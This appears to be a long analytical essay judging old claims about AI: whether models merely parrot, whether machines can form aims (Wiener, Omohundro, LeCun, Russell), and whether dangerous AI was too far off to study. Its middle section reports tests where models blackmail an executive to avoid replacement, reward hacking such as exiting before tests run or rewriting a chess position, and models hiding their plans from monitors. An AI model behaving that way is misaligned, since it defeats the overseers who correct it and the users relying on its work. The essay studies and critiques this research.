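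*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* appeared in reply within days. Alex Lawsen had written it with Claude, partly as a joke, and it had errors of its own, but two of its objections were serious. Listing all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks would have exceeded the models' output limit. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had been marked wrong for failing to solve an unsolvable problem. Lawsen also reported that models that couldn't list the moves for a large tower could write a short program that did.

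These objections don't explain all the failures. The models began failing at around eight to ten disks, where the moves fit comfortably within the limit, and they failed the river puzzle with as few as three pairs, which is solvable. The Apple researchers had found a real weakness in carrying out a long, dull procedure without a mistake. But that weakness doesn't show that the thinking is an illusion, since a person who loses track after 200 moves but can write a program to do the job understands the Tower of Hanoi quite well.

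A year later models were producing much longer chains of reasoning without an error. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) and a computer-checked version in Lean accompanied the proof. The same month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the subject, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that this proof also came with a Lean version and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had independently found the core of a refutation without human help.

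Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the models can't have been repeating them. "Parrot" might still describe such a system if recombining patterns counts as parroting, but then parroting can settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Critics were wrong if they took the word to mean that language models could only repeat what people had already worked out.

This does not count against Bender and Koller's own thesis, because that thesis is about systems that learn from form alone. Leading models now also learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers, and from whether the code they write runs. The thesis may therefore be true but apply to hardly any of the systems people use.

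### When the example fails and the argument doesn't

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form". She calls AI a "parlor trick" that works because people can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text. Her more testable complaint is that companies infer an ability such as reasoning from scores on a limited set of test questions. Without a theory of why the system gets them right, she argues, it may be doing something different from what the testers suppose. She also points to a 2022 review of cases where AI systems failed in use, and wants people to test such systems severely before relying on them.

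The second half of this is good advice, because a model can lose an ability from one version to the next without anybody noticing. Davis's frogs are a fair example. But the review is older than ChatGPT, so it can't establish how reliable today's models are. The proofs are a different kind of evidence from a test score, because a proof that passes Lean is correct whatever the system was doing inside. They are much weaker evidence of reliability where nothing like Lean catches the mistakes, such as when someone asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash.

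The failure of the examples did not refute Bender and Koller's argument about understanding. They reasoned that a model that learned only from form has no meaning, and that without meaning it can't add three and five. GPT-3 could add three and five, so at least one of these two steps is wrong, but its success doesn't establish which. Bender and Koller could give up the second step and keep the first.

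They can't do that and also keep the support that the examples once lent them. If a failure makes a theory more likely, a success has to make it less likely, because the probability you start with is the average of the two you might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(T) = P(T | failure) × P(failure) + P(T | success) × P(success)

Suppose that in early 2020 someone thought there was a 50% chance that text alone can't teach a model to understand. They think the next model has a 90% chance of failing at simple sums if this theory is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, since models in 2020 weren't very good. Seeing the model fail should raise their confidence in the theory from 50% to 60%, while seeing it succeed should lower it to 20%. Success would change their confidence more because they expected failure either way.

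A critic can avoid the loss by saying that the examples were only ever illustrations and that T predicts no particular failure. Michael said roughly this on Bender and Koller's behalf, and it is consistent. But then the failures never supported T, and T is no guide to what the next model will be unable to do. A critic who takes this position can still say that a chatbot doesn't mean what it writes, but needs another argument to claim that any task is beyond it.

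## Was it right to say that machines cannot develop aims of their own?

In 1960 the journal *Science* published a warning about machines and, four months later, a confident reply. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote the warning, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He objected to a popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People concluded from this assumption that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they "pooh-poohed" the dangers.

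His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. It reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to different features of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener worried about speed, because a fast machine can do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt from making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also worried that machines would take their instructions too literally, as magic does in stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might similarly win on points even if the country was lost. If we can't interfere once a machine has started, Wiener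 wrote, we need to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want.

The programmer whom the checkers program could beat was Arthur Samuel, and it was he who replied. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer, which begins, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He made claims of two kinds:

- *About will.* A machine has none. Anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.
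- *About behaviour.* Apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out that nobody put in. If a machine seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

Wiener had not said that machines have a will. In 1952 he had written that their dangers were "not those of an independent will", as Samuel himself later pointed out in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). Wiener's 1960 examples do not require a will either, since the bottle factory has none and still ruins its owner. Whether a machine could ever have a will is undecided because researchers have no agreed test, and whether one could feel is undecided for much the same reason.

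Samuel's claim about behaviour is true if it means only that a computer's program and data determine its output. But in that sense, even the factory owner's bankruptcy was something he had put in. The reply is reassuring only if it means that a machine won't pursue anything its programmer did not intend. That was already doubtful for learning programs like Samuel's, because he had specified how his program should learn but not the weights it would arrive at. It is much further from the truth for a large neural network, where nobody writes rules for getting from one intention to another.

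Samuel thought events had proved him right. In his 1981 comments he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and said they had become an almost paranoid obsession. He also pointed out that Wiener had himself been dismissive in 1952, when he thought computers would never be much good at storing and processing information. By 1981 computers had done little of the harm Wiener feared, but few of them learned anything.

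### Omohundro's chess robot

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" came back half a century later as a reason for concern. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, even if nobody programmed it to. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, used the example of a robot that judges every action solely by whether it will lead to more wins at chess:

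1. If someone unplugs the robot, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this.
2. If someone changes its goal, the robot will stop trying to win at chess. By its present goal that is a bad outcome, so it has a reason to prevent this too.
3. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both.
4. Copies of the robot could go on winning if it were destroyed, so it has a reason to make some.

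The last two steps come from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version on his website, Self-Aware Systems. Researchers now call the general idea instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. The robot can do all this without a survival instinct, because it needs only a goal and enough understanding of the world to work out that being unplugged would get in the way.

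In a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro said he would argue that this applied to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". Armstrong and colleagues divide his thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of an ordinary design *could* end up with these drives, and a strong one, that it very probably *would*. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, since each step makes the system better at what its designers built it to do.

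The strong claim needs further assumptions. People are intelligent and have goals, yet many of them turn down powerful careers and make little effort to become more rational. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly notes in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that someone you send for coffee does not start by accumulating all the resources in the world. Armstrong and colleagues add that a system which does not yet pursue a single goal relentlessly might see a danger in starting to, because it could lose other things it values. And a drive to gain resources only matters to other people if the system pursues it in harmful ways. So they value Omohundro's robot mainly as a simplified model that designers can compare with a real system, much as economists use supply and demand curves.

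They also noticed that critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger, and that somebody found a flaw in each one. They didn't count this as proof of the thesis, but they thought it was a reason to distrust the next easy answer.

### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

On 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those that did. They reasoned that AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they have no such instincts, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them. Intelligence by itself, they wrote, no more produces a wish to dominate "than horns do". Orangutans,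 for example, are very intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't compete for dominance. Zador and LeCun expected AI to disrupt jobs and to be used in weapons, but wrote that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

The article correctly distinguished intelligence from ambition. But even if evolution produces survival instincts, something else might produce them too. Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about when machines would seek power, points out this gap in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*. Omohundro had described another way such instincts could arise eleven years earlier, but the article did not mention it.

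LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where some of the best-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. The robot's best strategy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

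LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said designers could also add terms to the machine's objective when problems came up, or build a second machine to stop the first. He compared Russell's example to a car without brakes. Zador objected that pressing the button would be a poor strategy in practice because people would retaliate.

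A little algebra shows where they disagreed. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and failing is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the person switches it off on the way, r the chance that pressing the button itself ruins the delivery, and D the penalty that the designers have attached to harming people. The robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 − r − D if it presses, so it will press whenever

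r + D < p

In Russell's example, r and D are both zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough to satisfy the inequality. Zador was saying that r is large, and LeCun was saying that any sensible designer would make D large. The inequality has no term for evolution.

Zador's r is a weak safeguard, because it shrinks as the machine gets better at avoiding retaliation. LeCun's D is stronger, but it protects people only against harms the designers thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to write them all into an objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that it stopped because clicks had been the wrong objective, which a competent company had still given to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could answer that Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, as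 he said designers would.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, summed up the dispute as one about whether people can get a machine's objectives right. He thought it reasonable to hope so but not certain, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance while Russell was not. Zador agreed that aligning AI with human values was important and "not a solved problem". That is a good deal less confident than the article. (LeCun also thought it was too early to argue about systems that nobody knew how to design, which is a separate reason for dismissing the subject.)

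Turner thought both sides had missed the real questions, which were how likely it is that seeking power serves a machine's goal, and how likely a machine is to learn to do it. He and his colleagues later proved theorems about the first question. As a simple illustration, suppose a machine can choose among ten final states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a random value. For nine out of ten random goals, the best state is one in which the machine stays on. This lends some support to Omohundro's strong claim, but developers do not choose goals at random, and training does not produce machines that pursue a goal perfectly.

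Nobody in the debate dwelt on a third way machines could develop aims, which language models have since made important. Evolution shaped these models only indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. That text is full of people clinging to life, lying and scheming for power, and a model that learns to continue it can learn to behave the same way.

### Tests on language models

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which reports tests on sixteen models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model handled email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails it could learn that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told it to use the affair. These are some of the results:

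| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models processed the email and did no harm. The threat alone led many of them to resort to blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. Anthropic said it knew of no case like this in real use, and all of these models are now several generations old.

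The researchers gave the models their main goal, so the result fits Omohundro's weak claim better than the idea of a machine that spontaneously forms its own plans. It is still a difficulty for Zador and LeCun, because evolution had not shaped these systems and no designer had set out to make them protect themselves.

Models have also pursued the wrong aim in ordinary training. Developers train models on programming tasks by running tests on the code and rewarding the model when the code passes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported that one of the company's models learned during such training to make the program exit before all the tests had run, which the system counted as a pass. The developers wanted working code, but they had rewarded the model for passing the tests. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for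 planning such tricks in its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions instead of giving them up.

Such habits can persist after training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks. In one run it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out and submitted that. On another set of tasks it cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, perhaps because it couldn't see how METR would score them. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the cheating, since METR asked the model ten times whether it had done what the user intended and it answered no every time.

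Omohundro's chess player has a rough equivalent too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers told models to play against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In 74% of its games, o3 tried to rewrite the position instead of trying to win on the board. DeepSeek R1 did something the researchers counted as hacking in 8% of its games.

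### The lesson of the chimpanzees

The most careful objections to this research come from Christopher Summerfield and eleven colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often she would produce such an apt combination by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with the trainers, and found that they had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange, and funding for ape-language research soon disappeared.

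Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming" (secretly and strategically pursuing the wrong goals) has similar weaknesses, including a reliance on anecdotes. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another example, from Quanta Magazine, Hinton told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement "really doesn't want to be shut down". Transcripts of a test like the one he described show that the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered.

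Another objection is that an alarming story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better. If the model wavers between them, nobody worries. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming experiments also give a model two conflicting instructions, but in a story about shutdown or sabotage. In one well-known study of models that hide their abilities, the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that its blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

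Summerfield and colleagues also object to words like "pretending" and "knows". Models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations better than chance, and researchers have described this as models knowing when they are being evaluated. By that reasoning, a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes would know whether its own computer was indoors. Summerfield and colleagues prefer to compare a language model to an actor, since we can't learn how actors treat their friends from how convincingly they play gangsters.

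These objections are strong against the anecdotes and against anybody who reads 96% as the chance that a chatbot will blackmail its user. The rate of blackmail in real use depends on how often such situations come up, which no laboratory scenario can measure. But rare situations still matter if enough systems are running. If companies gave AI agents ten million tasks a day, and one task in a hundred million resembled Anthropic's scenario, such a task would come up about every ten days.

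The objection about missing controls applies less to the blackmail study than to many others, because Anthropic removed the threat and the conflict, and the behaviour stopped. The models were therefore probably responding to the situation rather than producing harmful text at random, though they could still have been role-playing.

Anthropic's researchers found some evidence on that question when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. One might have expected the reverse if it were merely acting out a story. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the model's own answers determined the groups, and whatever led it to label a run a test may also have made blackmail less likely. What a model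 writes about its beliefs is also an uncertain guide to what drives its behaviour.

Even if AI agents are only role-playing, that is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent sends the same commands whether the office it works in is fictional or real. Mitchell, who rejects talk of survival instincts in chatbots, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

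Most of these objections don't apply to the gaming of tests in training. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the developers wanted useful work from them, not a frightening story. The behaviour can also be described without a word like "scheming". Summerfield and colleagues accept that there is a large literature on it, and they count it among the good reasons to think scheming is possible in theory. They also say that Nim's signing was very similar. His trainers wanted sentences but rewarded almost any flurry of signs with food, so he learned to produce those instead. That explanation weakens the case that Nim could talk, but it also describes rather well the problem that worries people about Wiener's "purpose put into the machine".

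### What is left of the dismissal

Summerfield and colleagues think the methods used so far are too weak to support strong claims either way about whether current models scheme. They stress that they are not calling scheming by future models impossible or even unlikely, and they want better experiments because they think the risk deserves to be taken seriously. Others still make the bolder claim that machines can't develop aims of their own. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues that "properly designed" AI systems have goals that people control from outside, so they need not develop ambitions. That is probably true, but Russell and LeCun were arguing about whether developers can reliably design them properly.

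Amanda Gefter concludes in an essay for Quanta Magazine that we have no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and trick or destroy us to avoid being shut down, unless we tell them to. She relies partly on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that caring about survival requires something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fall apart if it does the wrong thing. A chatbot has nothing at stake because what it writes doesn't affect whether it continues to exist. On this view, self-preservation has to be a creature's core goal and can't be a by-product of some other goal.

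Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but Russell's coffee robot presses the button without caring about anything in Di Paolo's sense. "Unless we tell them to" is also a bigger exception than it looks, because in Wiener's and Omohundro's examples the trouble starts when people tell a machine to do something else, such as make bottles or win at chess.

Samuel's distinction between will and behaviour, which he drew in order to reassure people, therefore turns out to be useful for scoring:

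| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Wiener (1960): a machine may pursue a purpose that its makers did not really want | Upheld |
| Samuel (1960): a machine has no will | Undecided |
| Samuel (1960): a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified | Refuted for neural networks |
| Omohundro (2008), weak claim: AI systems can come to protect themselves or seek resources without anyone building this in | Upheld in theory; for self-protection, supported by tests in artificial settings |
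| Omohundro (2008), strong claim: almost all sufficiently powerful systems will do so | Undecided |
| Zador and LeCun (2019): intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate | Upheld |
| Zador and LeCun (2019): systems that did not evolve will have no survival instinct | Refuted if it means they won't act to preserve themselves; undecided if it means they won't care |
| LeCun (2019): designers can easily prevent such behaviour with safeguards | Mixed: training and instructions help, but some models have gamed their grading anyway |
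| Zador and LeCun (2019): robots will remain under our command | True so far; undecided as a forecast |

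## Was it right to say that dangerous AI was too far off to study?

In the 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun also said it was too early to argue about systems that nobody knew how to design. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had made this objection famous four years earlier. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil "for the same reason" that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be badly overcrowded in a few hundred years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

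His main evidence was machine translation. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the matching text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. When the interviewer asked about the next forty years, he concluded from this that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and added "I don't know".

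Ng kept using the comparison. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported it from a San Francisco conference. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported it again, along with his complaint that talk of evil AI distracted people from the jobs AI would destroy.

The comparison combines a forecast, that dangerous AI is very far off, with a judgement, that work on it now is useless. The judgement doesn't follow from the forecast. If preparing for dangerous AI takes L years, people have to start at least L years before AI becomes dangerous. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made roughly this case for early research. Its forecast for human-level AI was later than that of most AI scientists, but it still argued for starting early, on the grounds that safety would take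 several decades of research and coordination.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, put numbers on the forecast. In September 2016 he published an article in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. That March, the main American association for AI had sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied:

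| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and inferred that the experts saw no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom himself thought experts' predicted dates were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning we should also ignore climate change. They also noted that his headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

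Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Only 29 replied, though, so "more than half" may mean about fifteen people. The climate comparison also makes the case for worrying about AI look a little stronger than it was, because by 2016 scientists could measure warming and explain its cause, while nobody could describe how a superintelligent machine would work. But Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, which is that Etzioni took "more than 25 years", an answer about when superintelligence would arrive, and used it to answer whether to worry.

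In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that they still disagreed about many details and that "time will tell". So far, only the first row of the table can be checked. None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Dafoe and Russell also brought up a famous mistake. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

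Rutherford dismissed atomic energy because physicists of the time released it by firing particles at atoms, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard's idea avoided this problem. If a neutron breaks up a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, each of those can break up another nucleus. After 80 rounds the reaction has reached 2⁸⁰ nuclei, or about 10²⁴, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy because he judged it by the method he knew, which did have the limits he described. Lighthill was similarly right about unguided search but wrong about what might replace it. Ng's argument from the translation systems of 2015 has the same form, so the analogy fits to that extent.

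The comparison fits less well in other ways. Rutherford doubted that the thing could be done at all, whereas Ng and three quarters of Etzioni's fellows accepted that it would be done someday. Szilard also didn't know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction until after nuclear fission was discovered at the end of 1938. And people can pick a story from nuclear physics to suit either argument. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and no power station runs on it yet.

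Szilard's example also supports both sides of the debate over whether early work is useful. Because he took the idea of a chain reaction seriously, he patented it in 1934, arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, and was among the first to see what fission meant. But he could not have designed a safe reactor in 1933. Operators can control a reactor only because a small share of its neutrons come out seconds late, and physicists did not discover these delayed neutrons until 1939.

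### How good the forecasts have been

By 2012 researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates had a spread of 26 years among experts and 27 among everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that the dates were converging over time, and no visible difference between the two groups. They had expected this from research on expertise. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick, clear feedback on earlier judgements, which nobody who predicts human-level AI has had.

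A reader in 2015 should have concluded from this record that the experts didn't know how far off dangerous AI was. Simon had been decades too early about chess, and nothing in the database justified "hundreds of years" either.

People have done better with narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates experts had predicted for specific milestones, such as an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker. They were too early on six and too late on six, usually by only a little, which suggests no bias in either direction, at least up to then.

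In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. The two groups did about equally well on them overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

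AI was an exception. Both groups underestimated its progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, reports that superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

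The same models took all of those tests, so several misses may reflect one mistake, underestimating how fast language models would improve. Still, even the superforecasters did not expect a timescale as long as Ng's comparison to Mars implied. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would declare by 2030 that general AI existed, but about a 75% chance that he would do so by 2100.

The underestimates have continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous two years with events, including his own:

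| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
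| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd was assessing his own work, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but he mostly gave himself low marks. He found that only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen. The last row shows that the cautious forecasters were right about the economy.

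### Where forecasts stand

The most aggressive well-known forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They have since moved their dates both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later wrote that events were running somewhat slower than it had predicted, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that he then expected superintelligence around 2034. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

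The forecast dates then moved closer again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

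The large change came on 10 November. METR, the organisation that caught o3 cheating, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup of this size less than a 4% chance by November.

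All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reached similar dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Using the 1.7 in their main model gives February 2027.

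Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and say it may contain modelling errors. The biggest influence on it was one estimate, with a wide range, about one company. A model that gave less than a 4% chance to what then happened could easily be wrong again, in either direction. Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause, so a reader might suspect them of preferring alarming dates, but that would not explain why they pushed their dates back before.

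Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* for Nextgov/FCW. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's date for general AI went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of a book that argues for halting AI development, uses these figures to show how often progress surprises people. Someone who already weighs all the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so two large moves in the same direction weakly suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly.

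Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI's effects will arrive slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity, when factories had to be rebuilt before electric motors made them much more productive. In a follow-up that September, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute also expects superintelligence much later than company leaders have promised, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*.

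The economic evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI has had little effect on GDP or employment. The panel's record is less encouraging, because it supplied several of the forecasts that Todd found too slow. The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting what will happen inside a few AI companies, which can adopt their own inventions immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a very capable system has little power until people connect it to things that matter, though how much protection that gives depends on how quickly people do so.

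Ng's forecast scores "undecided", because superintelligence has not arrived, but it looks much worse than it did in 2015. The observation behind it has held up, since language models still learn from far more text than any person could read. Even so, they have become good translators and have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The fellows' forecast is also undecided, and will stay so until 2041 unless superintelligence arrives first. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the six who chose "10–25 years" will have been the best informed.

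Ng has not changed his conclusion, but he now relies less on the argument that dangerous AI is far off. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said that companies were spreading fear for publicity and to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. In the 2022 tournament, the median by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, the more sceptical group. Even the lower figure is about 38,000 times Ng's. None of these estimates can be checked, but Ng's requires by far the most certainty.

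### Did the early work turn out to be useful?

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman gave a better argument than Ng's for waiting. He compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut such views, answers that researchers have published a good deal on AI safety without a superintelligence to experiment on. But publication alone doesn't show that the work is useful. The survey's reply to Ng's comparison is stronger. It argues that we are already spending heavily on the journey, so the problem is more like moving everyone to Mars without considering "what we might breathe, drink, or eat" there.

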